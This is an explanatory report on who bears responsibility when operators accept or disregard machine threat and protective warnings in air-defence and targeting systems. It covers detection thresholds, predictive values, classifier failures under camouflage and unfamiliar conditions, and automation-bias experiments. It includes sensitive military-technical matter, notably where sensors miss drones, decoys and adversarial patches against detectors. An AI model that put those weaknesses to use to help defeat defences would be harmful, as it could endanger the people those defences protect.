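# Human Responsibility for Accepting or Disregarding Machine Threat Warnings in Weapon Systems

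## Machine warnings, human decisions and kinds of responsibility

Many weapon systems carry sensors and software that detect objects, classify them and show a person the result. A ship's radar may classify an approaching object as a missile, and targeting software may mark a building as a school. The person who receives such a warning can act on it or disregard it. Either choice can kill people, for example if the person fires on an airliner misclassified as a missile or ignores a warning about a real one. Those who may be responsible for the deaths include the person at the console, the commander who switched the system on, the people who built it and the state that fields it. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and moral philosophers have all studied how to assign this responsibility.

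A hypothetical case helps to define the terms. An operator sits at the console of an air-defence battery guarding a port. Her radar has picked up an object 15 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres a second. The software has labelled the object's track (the series of positions the radar has recorded) as hostile. The object will be over the port in a minute. The launcher will not fire unless she presses a button. She has a radio, a second screen showing civil flight schedules, and a commander who is busy on another line.

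The label on her screen is a threat warning, a machine's report that something it has detected is hostile or about to attack. Machines have produced such reports for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range, first went to sea in 1980. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), an official fact sheet, describes it as automatically detecting, evaluating, tracking and engaging anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel, notes that most air-defence systems include some automatic or aided tool for recognising targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, commissioned the report and published it with its own observations.

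A protective warning is a machine's report that a target may be civilian, friendly or otherwise not to be attacked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software that gives such warnings, which Palantir, a data contractor for the US military, demonstrated in Washington in 2025. When an officer proposes a target, the software searches a circle around it for schools, hospitals, housing and similar sites. It uses lists the commander has chosen and the No Strike List, a standing register of certain civilian facilities around the world. An optional AI tool also scans material such as videos, photographs and aid workers' reports for signs of civilians, and the officer confirms or rejects what it finds. The vendor's demonstration showed what the software can display, but not how often it is right. A warning may fail to appear because the commander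 set too small a search radius or the No Strike List was out of date, and either can happen long before the strike.

Accepting a warning means acting as it indicates, and disregarding it means receiving it but not acting on it, whether through judgement, distrust or inattention. Both terms describe what a person does, regardless of what they believe. If the operator at the port is sure that the track is a missile but holds fire because the wreckage would land on a crowded ferry, she has disregarded the warning, perhaps rightly.

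### Who comes to harm

A threat warning is either true or false, and the operator either accepts or disregards it. The table shows who comes to harm in each of the four cases.

| Threat warning | Operator accepts it and fires | Operator disregards it and holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| True: the object is attacking | The enemy (no one, if the object has no crew) | Own forces, or the civilians they protect |
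| False: the object is harmless | Civilians or own forces | No one |

The operator decides whether to accept or disregard a warning, but she sees only the machine's label, not the facts about the object that make the warning true or false. Accepting a false warning can cause wrongful deaths, and disregarding a true one can let an attack through. A fixed habit prevents only one of these errors. An operator who fires at every warning will shoot at something harmless at the first false alarm, and one who never fires will fail to stop the first real attack.

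With a protective warning, acceptance means holding fire, and the harms change places.

| Protective warning | Operator accepts it and holds fire | Operator disregards it and fires |
|---|---|---|
| True: the target is civilian or friendly | No one | Civilians or own forces |
| False: the target is an enemy | Own forces or civilians, if the enemy goes on to attack | The enemy |

Deferring to the machine kills an airliner's passengers in the first table but saves them in the second, so advice to "trust the system less" is useless until someone specifies which kind of warning it applies to.

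The harm from wrongly holding fire is easy to overlook because it occurs later and somewhere else. David Deptula, a retired US general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules once made US forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asked how many people died as a result. Nobody can answer that without knowing what Omar's death would have changed, and no machine warning was involved. But his reasoning also applies to an officer who spares an enemy headquarters because an old list still shows it as a clinic.

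One object can also trigger both kinds of warning. Suppose the second screen at the port matches the hostile track to an airliner that is running late. The operator must then disregard either the protective warning by firing or the threat warning by holding fire. She can no longer just follow the machine, and has perhaps 40 seconds left to decide which warning deserves more weight.

### Disregarding a weapon that needs no permission

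A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention in those tasks, although the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition. Even when a weapon needs nobody's consent to attack, people can still have warnings to accept or disregard, because they can make decisions before and after it selects a target. Many weapons that produce the same warnings do require consent.

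The port battery works in approval mode, firing only if a person consents, so strictly speaking it is not a LAWS. However, its software may be much the same as the software in a LAWS. Holland Michel observes that the target-recognition tools that now advise people could perform the same task inside an autonomous weapon.

In veto mode, the weapon fires unless a person stops it in time. Most autonomous weapons operate this way today. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, almost all of them have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. The Pentagon's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon system expressly includes weapons that operators can override (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*,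 2023).

Doing nothing has opposite effects in the two modes. If the port operator faints, a battery in approval mode does not fire, but a battery in veto mode does. Inattention to a threat warning therefore amounts to disregarding it in approval mode, while in veto mode it has the same effect as accepting it, even though nobody has judged the warning. The usefulness of a veto also depends on how much time the operator has to use it. Phalanx fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute against aircraft and missiles from a magazine of 1,550. At that rate, the magazine would be empty before an operator who needed 21 seconds to find the right control could stop the gun.

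People also decide whether to activate a weapon and whether to leave it running. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not yet know what it will detect, and so accepts all its warnings in advance. A crew that switches it off after a run of false alarms disregards every warning it would have given, including any true ones. The ICRC places the start of an attack at activation. It argues that humans must judge whether an attack is lawful, and that they must do so before activation because the weapon then selects targets without them. It concedes that others date the start of an attack differently. The argument is most convincing for a weapon that nobody can call back. If an operator supervising a gun can still cancel the shot, she can also judge it, and her decision then matters alongside the commander's.

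Real systems occupy different places on this scale:

- Decision-support systems, meaning software that analyses data and advises a person who then decides, belong to approval mode, though Holland Michel warns that the person's role can shrink to approving or rejecting a finished plan.
- Missile-defence batteries can work in either mode, and the US Department of Defense, in a 2012 directive that it replaced in 2023, permitted supervised autonomous fire to protect manned bases against sudden or massed attacks, though never with people as the selected targets.
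- Close-in naval guns such as Phalanx work in veto mode against missiles and aircraft, but a 2004 page from the U.S. Navy describes a "man-in-the-loop" arrangement against small boats, so one gun can sit at two points on the scale.
- Certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, can strike without further consent, and if they have no link to an operator the launch is the last human decision.

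Drones in Ukraine have reportedly attacked without human control. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a June 2026 claim, based on a drone developer's account, that ten Ukrainian drones identified and attacked Russian soldiers by themselves while cut off from their communications link. The same article describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. It carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. If they are right, no one could have received a warning from it after launch, and whatever responsibility its users bear comes from the decision to launch it.

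It is more useful to sort these cases by what a person must do, or fail to do, for the weapon to fire than by the usual labels. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July 2026, says that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons.

### Six meanings of "responsible"

If the port operator fires and the object turns out to be an airliner, people who ask who is responsible may be asking different questions.

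- Causal responsibility is how much a person's own contribution determined the outcome.
- Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a post, such as checking a track against the flight schedules.
- Moral responsibility is a matter of whether someone deserves blame or credit, given what they knew and what they could have done.
- Criminal responsibility is guilt of an offence that a court can punish, and it usually requires a particular state of mind, such as intent.
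- Disciplinary responsibility exposes a member of the armed forces to internal penalties, such as a reprimand or loss of command, for breaking orders or falling below a standard.
- State responsibility is what a country owes under international law for the wrongful acts of its forces, whether or not any individual is guilty.

These kinds of responsibility can easily fall on different people. In this version of the story, the sergeant who maintained the battery forgot to load the week's flight schedules, so no protective warning appeared. The commander had seen the software mislabel two airliners that month, but he left the system running and did not tell the crew. The operator made the radio call her procedure required, heard no reply, and fired with ten seconds left.

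She launched the missile, but almost any operator who saw that label and that empty second screen would have done the same, so her causal share is small. She performed the duties of her role, while the sergeant and the commander failed in theirs. The sergeant's lapse is an ordinary disciplinary matter. The commander bears the most moral blame because he knew about the false alarms. A criminal court might convict nobody if nobody meant to hit civilians and the offence does not cover carelessness. The state may still have to answer to the countries whose citizens were on board.

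Suppose instead that the label was correct, and the operator held fire while the missile killed nine dockworkers. The enemy launched the missile and so bears much of the causal responsibility. If the attack was unlawful, the enemy probably bears the criminal and state responsibility too. The operator's share of responsibility depends on why she disregarded the warning. She may have matched the track to an airliner on good but misleading evidence, in which case she did her job even though people died. If she was asleep, she failed in her role, can expect discipline, and deserves some of the blame for deaths she could have prevented.

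None of the six kinds of responsibility falls on the software. In its observations on Holland Michel's report, the ICRC maintains that individuals and their commanders are responsible for the legal judgements behind an attack and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine or a computer program. Responsibility must still be divided among the people involved, and Holland Michel describes two risks in doing so, without estimating how common either is. The first is that the last user in the chain takes the blame for failures she had no power to judge, becoming what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". At the port, that would mean punishing the operator because she pressed the button. The second is that responsibility spreads so thinly that everyone can disown it. The sergeant could blame the software, the programmer the commander, and the commander the operator. If all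 these excuses were sound, the deaths of the airliner's passengers would be a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which no one meets the conditions of responsibility.

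## How sensors and classifiers produce a warning, and how far it can be trusted

Before the word "hostile" appeared on the port operator's screen, the battery had to detect an object, track it, combine data from several sensors, classify the object and compare a score with a threshold. A mistake at any of these steps can cause a false warning or prevent a correct one. Even when every step works as designed, the chance that a warning is correct depends on what share of the objects near the port are hostile.

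### From sensor to screen

Air-defence radars send out radio pulses and measure the reflections to find an object's position and speed, by day or night. But engineers optimised many of them for fast, high-flying jets, and a small drone near the ground reflects little and gets lost among echoes from the terrain. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, a report for the think tank CNAS, compare radar with the cameras, microphones and radio receivers that armies also use against drones. *EchoHawk* (2026), a paper on detecting drones by sound, describes similar weaknesses in these sensors, and *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) adds that birds cause false alarms on radar. The table also includes identification friend or foe (IFF), here meaning a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder replies to automatically.

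| Sensor | What it registers | Possible causes of a false alarm | Possible causes of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Reflections of its own radio pulses | Birds, echoes from the ground | Small, slow, low-flying drones; jamming |
| Cameras, visible-light and infrared | Light or heat | Similar shapes and heat sources | Fog, rain, darkness, anything in the line of sight |
| Microphones | Motor and propeller noise | Other machines | Distance, wind, background noise |
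| Radio receivers | Signals between a drone and its pilot | Friendly drones of the same commercial model | Drones that fly themselves and transmit little or nothing |
| IFF | Coded replies from friendly aircraft | Friendly or civilian aircraft that do not reply | Enemy aircraft that imitate a valid reply |

A valid IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. An airliner has no military codes to answer with, and a friendly pilot's transponder may be broken or loaded with expired codes. Small drones are even harder to identify. Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that this is especially difficult where both sides fly the same commercial models, as in Ukraine.

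A radar produces separate detections, and tracking software has to work out which ones belong to the same object. It predicts where each known object should be at the next sweep and attaches a nearby detection to that object's track. When two aircraft cross, the software can swap their detections and give an airliner the track history, and perhaps the hostile label, of an attacking jet. Delay also causes errors. If an aircraft is flying at 250 metres a second, a position that reaches the screen four seconds late is wrong by a kilometre.

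Fusion combines the data from several sensors into one picture. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), for instance, links Sentinel and Patriot radars, Patriot launchers and operations centres in a single fire-control network, according to *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. Sensors can also cue one another, as when a cheap microphone or radio receiver detects something unusual and a camera or radar then checks it. Fusion software must first determine whether two sensors have detected the same thing. If it pairs the noise of a tractor with the radar echo of a goose, the operator gets a drone warning that seems to have two independent sources.

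The next step is to decide what the object is. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that finds targets in radar images, separates detection, which locates a possible target, from classification, which assigns it to a category. A system can detect an object correctly and still misclassify it, as when US Patriot batteries classified friendly jets as missiles in 2003. Some classifiers apply written rules about speed, height and heading. Others learn their rules from labelled examples, and nobody writes those rules down. Decoys are meant to cause classification errors. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe wooden Ukrainian decoys that have drawn expensive Russian munitions, and costlier ones that also imitate the heat, radar and radio signatures of real equipment.

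A classifier usually outputs a score, which triggers a warning if it passes a threshold that someone has set. The display may then omit most of the information that would help the operator judge the warning. A red symbol can look the same whether the score barely passed the threshold or far exceeded it, and whether the aircraft failed to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal or never received it.

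### Sensitivity and threshold

In signal detection theory, how well a detector distinguishes threats from harmless objects is separate from how readily it raises an alarm. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) applies the theory to people who work with alarm systems. Suppose the software gives every object a score that rises with its resemblance to a threat. Harmless objects' scores cluster around a low average and threats' scores around a higher one, but the clusters overlap, so a few airliners score higher than a few missiles. Detection sensitivity (d') is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. At a d' of zero, the detector does no better than guessing. The threshold is the score at which a warning appears, and an engineer can move it without changing d'.

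In this invented example, a detector warns of 95% of hostile objects and 2% of harmless ones, and 100 of the 20,000 objects that pass the port are hostile. If the detector's scores for hostile and harmless objects form bell curves of equal width, its d' is about 3.7. The example shows how the same detector would perform at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Threats detected | Threats missed | False alarms |
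|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | about 1,690 |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 398 |
| High | 73 | 27 | 20 |

Raising the threshold from middle to high removes 378 false alarms but causes the system to miss 22 more attacks. Whoever sets the threshold makes that trade-off in advance, possibly years before the operator uses the system. If the operator fires on an airliner because of a false alarm, or gets no warning of a missile that scored just below the threshold, that choice of threshold is part of the cause.

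Only a higher d' can reduce both errors at once, and achieving it often takes more time. Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (*Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation*, 2026) built a neural network that recognises drones by sound. They set its threshold so that 1% of recordings without a drone would trigger a false alarm. For drones 100 to 150 metres away, the network detected 52% of one-second recordings and 67.5% of two-second ones. The extra second matters little when a hobby drone hovers over a stadium, but for the port operator it means the object is 250 metres closer.

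### How often a warning is right

The operator does not need to know how often the detector warns of a threat when there is one. She needs the reverse: how often there is a threat when the detector has warned of one. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), and Bayes' rule gives it:

PPV = (D × B) / (D × B + F × (1 − B))

Here D is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate and B is the base rate, the share of detected objects that really are threats.

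At the middle threshold, the system detects 95% of hostile objects and gives false alarms for 2% of the rest. If 1 object in 200 is hostile, 20,000 objects produce 95 true warnings and 398 false ones, so about 19% of the warnings are right. If a raid begins and 1 object in 5 is hostile, the same number of objects produces 3,800 true warnings and 320 false ones, so about 92% are right, even though the detector, the threshold and the label on the screen are the same.

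The operator should therefore respond differently in the two situations. On the quiet day, when four in five warnings are false, a warning is a good reason to make a radio call, alert the commander and point a camera at the object, but on its own it is a poor reason to launch a missile. During the raid, an operator with seconds left has a far stronger case for firing, although about 1 warning in 13 is still false. The absence of a warning is also less reassuring during the raid, when about 1 in 80 objects without one is hostile, compared with about 1 in 3,900 on the quiet day.

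Douer and Meyer give a formula for how much evidence a person should demand before treating an object as a threat. Written with losses in place of their payoffs, it is:

Required evidence = ((1 − p) / p) × (loss from acting against a harmless object / loss from ignoring a hostile one)

Here p is the probability that the object is hostile before she looks at her own evidence. The result is the likelihood ratio she needs to justify firing, meaning how many times more probable her evidence must be if the object is hostile than if it is harmless. With a base rate of 1 in 200 and equal losses, the required ratio is 199. The machine's warning raises p to 19% and lowers the ratio to about 4. So a warning that is probably false should still change what she does, because she then needs much less additional evidence to fire. The ratio falls further if she thinks a missed attack would be worse than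 a mistaken shot, and rises if the second screen suggests 180 passengers on board.

All this assumes that she has evidence of her own. If her second screen repeats data from the same radar, it adds nothing. If a second sensor, also with 95% detection and 2% false alarms, confirms the quiet-day warning, and the two sensors make their mistakes independently, the probability of a real threat rises from 19% to about 92%. But a decoy with both a convincing shape and a convincing heat signature can fool radar and infrared together, and then the confirmation adds very little.

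The base rate is also hard to know because nobody can count hostile objects in advance. The operator or her commander has to estimate it from intelligence, the location and the time of day. An object on a scheduled air route, for example, is less likely to be hostile than one coming in low from the sea. But if the classifier has already used the air route in its score, the operator will count the same fact twice if she adjusts for it again.

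Real detectors face very low base rates. Reuter and colleagues note that a false-alarm rate of 1% means roughly 36 false one-second detections an hour. Suppose a drone comes within range for one minute a day and the network detects 92% of those seconds, as it did in familiar conditions. At that false-alarm rate, it would produce about 55 true detections and 863 false ones a day, so only 6% of its detections would be correct (a PPV of 6%). In practice, engineers would reduce the number of alarms a guard has to deal with by merging detections over time or checking them with another sensor, as Reuter and colleagues recommend. They also suggest that a microphone working alone would need a stricter threshold and would therefore miss more drones.

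### Confidence scores in unfamiliar conditions

Some displays could show a score such as "90% confident" instead of a bare label. The score is useful if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. A tester can check this by collecting all the outputs with a confidence near 90%, counting how many were right, and repeating the process at other levels. Calibration is different from sensitivity. At a port where 1 in 200 objects is hostile, software that gave every object a 0.5% chance of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it couldn't distinguish hostile objects from harmless ones.

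Calibration can fail without any fault in the software. Suppose a manufacturer calibrates a classifier on a test set in which half the objects are hostile, and an army then installs it at the port, where only 1 in 200 objects is hostile. Even if airliners and missiles look exactly as they did in the test, an object with a score of 90% now has about a 4% chance of being hostile, because the base rate is so much lower. An operator who reads the score as a probability will greatly overestimate the threat unless someone has corrected it for the local base rate.

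The objects usually look different as well. A classifier may give a confident answer about an object unlike those it was trained on. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) tests this on civilian images, using a classifier's own confidence to reject unfamiliar ones. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted an average of 43% of the unfamiliar ones, ranging from 14% to 58% across image collections. Most of the alternative scoring methods did better, so the error rate depends partly on which score the engineers choose, but several of the strongest still accepted more than a quarter of the unfamiliar images.

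Camouflage is a deliberate way to create the same problem. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage. They measured its mean average precision, which combines finding a vehicle, placing a box around it and naming its type. The detector scored 86.6 out of 100 on 190 test photographs of vehicles without camouflage, and 56.8 on 303 photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or special multispectral coverings. The photographs were taken close up from the ground and the vehicles generally remained clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The types included the Russian T-90 and the American M1A2, and confusing those two could mean confusing enemy and friend.

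The same team then added AI-generated pictures of camouflage to the training set, and the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9. But the method depends on knowing what the enemy's camouflage looks like. For multispectral coverings, which are rare in ordinary photographs, the generated pictures lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9. The score recovered only after the team adapted the image generator using 14 real examples.

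Performance can also vary widely within one war. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran a general-purpose image classifier on 289 pictures of vehicles cropped from three videos from Ukraine. It identified the type of vehicle correctly 81% of the time in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third, a difference they link to video quality. They had not trained it for the task, and a specialised classifier would probably do better. Still, an overall average would have hidden that the classifier was wrong more than half the time on the second video.

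Sound detectors also lose accuracy in unfamiliar conditions. The best version that Reuter and colleagues built for such conditions detected an average of 82.5% of drone recordings with unfamiliar microphones, sites and drones, and 66% in the hardest collection. Distance had a larger effect. Versions first trained to recognise everyday sounds detected about 99% of recordings within 50 metres, 52% to 58% at 100 to 150 metres, and almost none beyond 200 metres. False alarms depended on the surroundings. Traffic noise triggered them about 1% of the time, which was the intended rate, but washing machines and chainsaws did so about 16% of the time and insects 14%. A single error rate for this detector would be misleading without the distance and the local noises.

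An enemy can also attack the software itself. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that printed patterns could lower a detector's confidence outdoors, although they used an older detector whose workings they knew fully, and success in digital tests did not carry over directly. *AutoDetect* (2025) deals with poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training images, so the fault is present before the crew receives the weapon. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tests AI systems by attacking them in a programme called *SABER*. The programme's premise is that researchers have tried these attacks only under fairly clean conditions, so the risks on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that nobody yet has a well-developed way to assess fielded systems for these weaknesses.

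### What testing can show

None of these figures is the error rate of a fielded weapon, because researchers publish results for sounds and photographs they can collect, while armies keep the performance of their air-defence systems secret. In April 2025 DOT&E issued a classified assessment of the US Army's new air-defence radar, the Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor, and it plans to classify the early fielding report as well. Its annual assessment of the whole US Missile Defense System is also classified, according to DOT&E's *Executive Summary*. Armies have good reason for this secrecy, since an enemy who knew at what range a radar misses drones would fly them there. But it also prevents outsiders, including the families of people killed by mistake, from checking a claim that the system was reliable.

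Public test results often come from the manufacturer. *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (ASDNews, 2025), a Northrop Grumman press release, reports that IBCS has succeeded in all 32 of its flight tests since 2015. This is an achievement, but it is limited evidence of reliability. Even if every flight had been an independent trial under combat conditions, 32 straight successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9%, at a 95% confidence level. Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand attempts, at the same confidence level, would take about 3,000 flights without a failure. A count of successful tests also doesn't provide a false-alarm rate, which depends on how the system treats harmless aircraft.

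The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure than the detection rate. Harmless aircraft are plentiful, so a battery can measure its false-alarm rate by running in peacetime with the launcher off. To measure the detection rate, testers have to build or imitate threats. Pettyjohn and Campbell complain that the Pentagon often tests prototypes against unrealistic copies of enemy drones, which produces "a false sense of confidence". DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more open-air test ranges and for ranges to reproduce an enemy's current and future tactics.

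Test data can make a system look more accurate than it is in less obvious ways. *EchoHawk* examines leakage between recording sessions. If clips from one afternoon's recording end up in both the training and test sets, software can score well by recognising that afternoon's background hum rather than the drone. Reuter and colleagues prevented this by keeping each session within a single set. *AutoDetect* notes that large, representative public collections of military images are scarce, so there may be too few images to separate them this strictly.

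More testing would help, but it cannot cover every case. Alblas and colleagues explain that engineers can work through the possible failures of a system with written rules, but nobody can try every image that a learned classifier might receive. Engineers can only test a finite sample and hope that the battlefield resembles it, and an enemy has good reason to make it differ. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that Russian and Ukrainian forces now steer some attack drones through fibre-optic cables to avoid jamming. These drones send no radio signal to their pilots, so a radio receiver that detected 95% of last year's drones may detect none of them. The lawyers who review a new weapon before a state fields it have to rely on the same performance figures, which can go out of date.

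The operator can only partly know her system's error rate, and she learns it mostly from other people. Builders and testers can give her the detection and false-alarm rates, along with the conditions in which they measured them. Intelligence staff can estimate the base rate of real threats, and her commander can make sure she receives all of this information. If they tell her only that the system is "95% accurate", she cannot work out how far to trust a warning, because she does not even know which kind of error the figure covers.

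Her own experience fills only part of the gap. Suppose 200 harmless aircraft pass the port every day for a year and nobody attacks. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, her crew will see about 1,460 warnings, all of them false. By then they will know the false-alarm rate very well, but they will have learned nothing about how many attacks the system would miss. Their year of false alarms will also be a poor guide to the next warning once a raid begins.

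## Why operators follow or disregard warnings

During its quiet year, the crew at the port saw about 1,460 warnings and no attacks. The operator has formed habits for responding to warnings and for watching the raw radar picture when there are none. Researchers call it compliance when an operator acts on an alarm, and reliance when the operator relaxes or turns to other work while the alarm is silent. Joachim Meyer drew this distinction in 2001.

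Meyer (2004) argued that compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (assuming there is no threat when there is no alarm) should depend on different facts. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) set out and tested this argument. Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that an alarm is right. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that an object is harmless when the machine has not warned of it. False alarms chiefly lower the PPV, and misses chiefly lower the NPV. An operator who keeps getting false alarms should therefore become slower to act on them but still assume there is no threat when the system gives no alarm. If she learns that the system missed a drone, she should watch the radar more closely but answer alarms as promptly as before.

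### What false alarms and misses do to people

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick and, at the same time, press a key whenever a hard-to-read gauge left its permitted range. Some had no help with the gauge, some had an alarm that was always right, and the rest had an alarm that was right on only 60% of trials. The experimenters told those with the unreliable alarm whether it would err by giving false alarms or by missing failures.

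Students whose alarm missed failures behaved much as Meyer's argument predicts. They responded to every true alarm, and they watched the gauge well enough to catch 95% of the failures the alarm missed. False alarms harmed performance more than misses did. Students whose alarm gave false alarms distinguished real failures from normal readings less well (d' = 2.04) than students whose alarm missed failures (2.61) or students with no alarm (3.03). Their joystick work was also worse than that of students with the perfect alarm, even while their own alarm was silent. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could have trusted its silence, but they apparently kept checking the gauge. Each group had only about eight students, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

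In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked pilots' eyes during simulated drone flights. Frequent false alarms drew the pilots' gaze to the instruments the alarm monitored and away from their other tasks.

Wiczorek and her co-authors tested a machine that produced both misses and false alarms. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images and answered "threat" or "no threat" after seeing the machine's red or green cue. The accuracy of the green cues, either 75% or 95%, had no measurable effect on how readily students followed the red ones. But when only 75% of the red cues were right, the students stopped using the green ones too, although 90% of those were correct. Misses therefore mainly reduce reliance on the all-clear, while false alarms can reduce both that reliance and compliance with alarms.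 Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to alarms than to silence, or may fear a miss more than a false alarm.

Lowering the port's warning threshold from middle to low catches four more attacks in every hundred but adds about 1,290 false alarms. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, engineers in almost all safety-related workplaces set thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, and most of the resulting alarms are false. Operators may then respond more slowly or less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. If the port's crew begins to ignore even one true warning in twenty, the attacks they ignore will outnumber the extra ones the lower threshold catches.

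The cry-wolf effect is common but not universal. In the driving experiments reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. In some earlier simulator studies, drivers complied about equally at different false-alarm rates. The PPV alone is therefore not enough to predict how a crew will behave.

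### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the field its usual terms for bad outcomes with automation. "Misuse" means relying on a machine more than it deserves, and "disuse" means giving it too little weight. "Use" is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. "Abuse" occurs when designers and managers automate a task without enough thought for the people who have to work with the result.

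Compliance and reliance describe what someone did, whereas misuse and disuse are criticisms of it, and the outcome doesn't determine whether the criticism is fair. During the raid, when 92% of warnings are right, an operator who fires with seconds left and hits an airliner may have trusted the machine as much as she should have. On the quiet day, when 19% are right, an operator who fires without making a radio call has misused the machine even if she hits a missile. The concept of abuse also places some responsibility on the operator's superiors. A manager who chose the low threshold without asking how 1,690 false alarms would affect the crew is partly to blame for the operator's disuse.

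### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Most experiments on military decisions have studied errors of commission.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and its advice was random. When it disagreed, 135 people in a laboratory reversed their identification 58% of the time, and 423 people online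 did so 67% of the time. In those trials, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Participants switched in 23% of the trials with advice. For AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a middling background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI leads to overconfidence in it. But the rates count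 switches to both right and wrong answers, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean better judgement.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They focused on the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences, they estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets made the wrong switch in about 8% of trials and civilians in about 18%.

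The sevenfold difference between these numbers is not a reliable measure of how much more readily people follow a robot than cadets follow software. Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the machine disagreed, whereas the West Point figures include trials in which a participant's first answer was already the same wrong one. The tasks also differed, because a cadet could look at the wing again, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory of a picture shown for 650 milliseconds. They had good reason to be unsure, and those who gave way had started out less confident (about 49%, against 66% for those who held firm in the laboratory). The port operator is in the same position if her only evidence is the software's own label, and telling her to think critically will not help unless she has other evidence to check it against.

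Time pressure and workload make checking harder still. In Horowitz and Kahn's data, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds both gave people less time and hid some features, so the effect of time alone is unclear. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a hypothetical fighter pilot supervising armed drones who gets a rapid list of targets and, in the rush, overlooks that one of them is a civilian aircraft. Dixon's students had a similar problem in practice, with only a joystick and a gauge to manage.

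A machine's good performance can encourage automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. A crew that has seen its software identify 500 aircraft correctly has good reason to trust it on the next one, but little practice at noticing when it is wrong.

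Expecting an attack and trusting the machine affect an operator's response to warnings differently. If intelligence staff have told the operator to expect missiles that night, she will be quicker to accept a threat warning and quicker to dismiss a warning that the target may not be hostile. An operator influenced only by automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, would accept both. To find out whether expectation or automation bias led to a wrongful shot, an investigator should check how the crew responded to the machine's other outputs that night, particularly any that suggested the aircraft was civilian.

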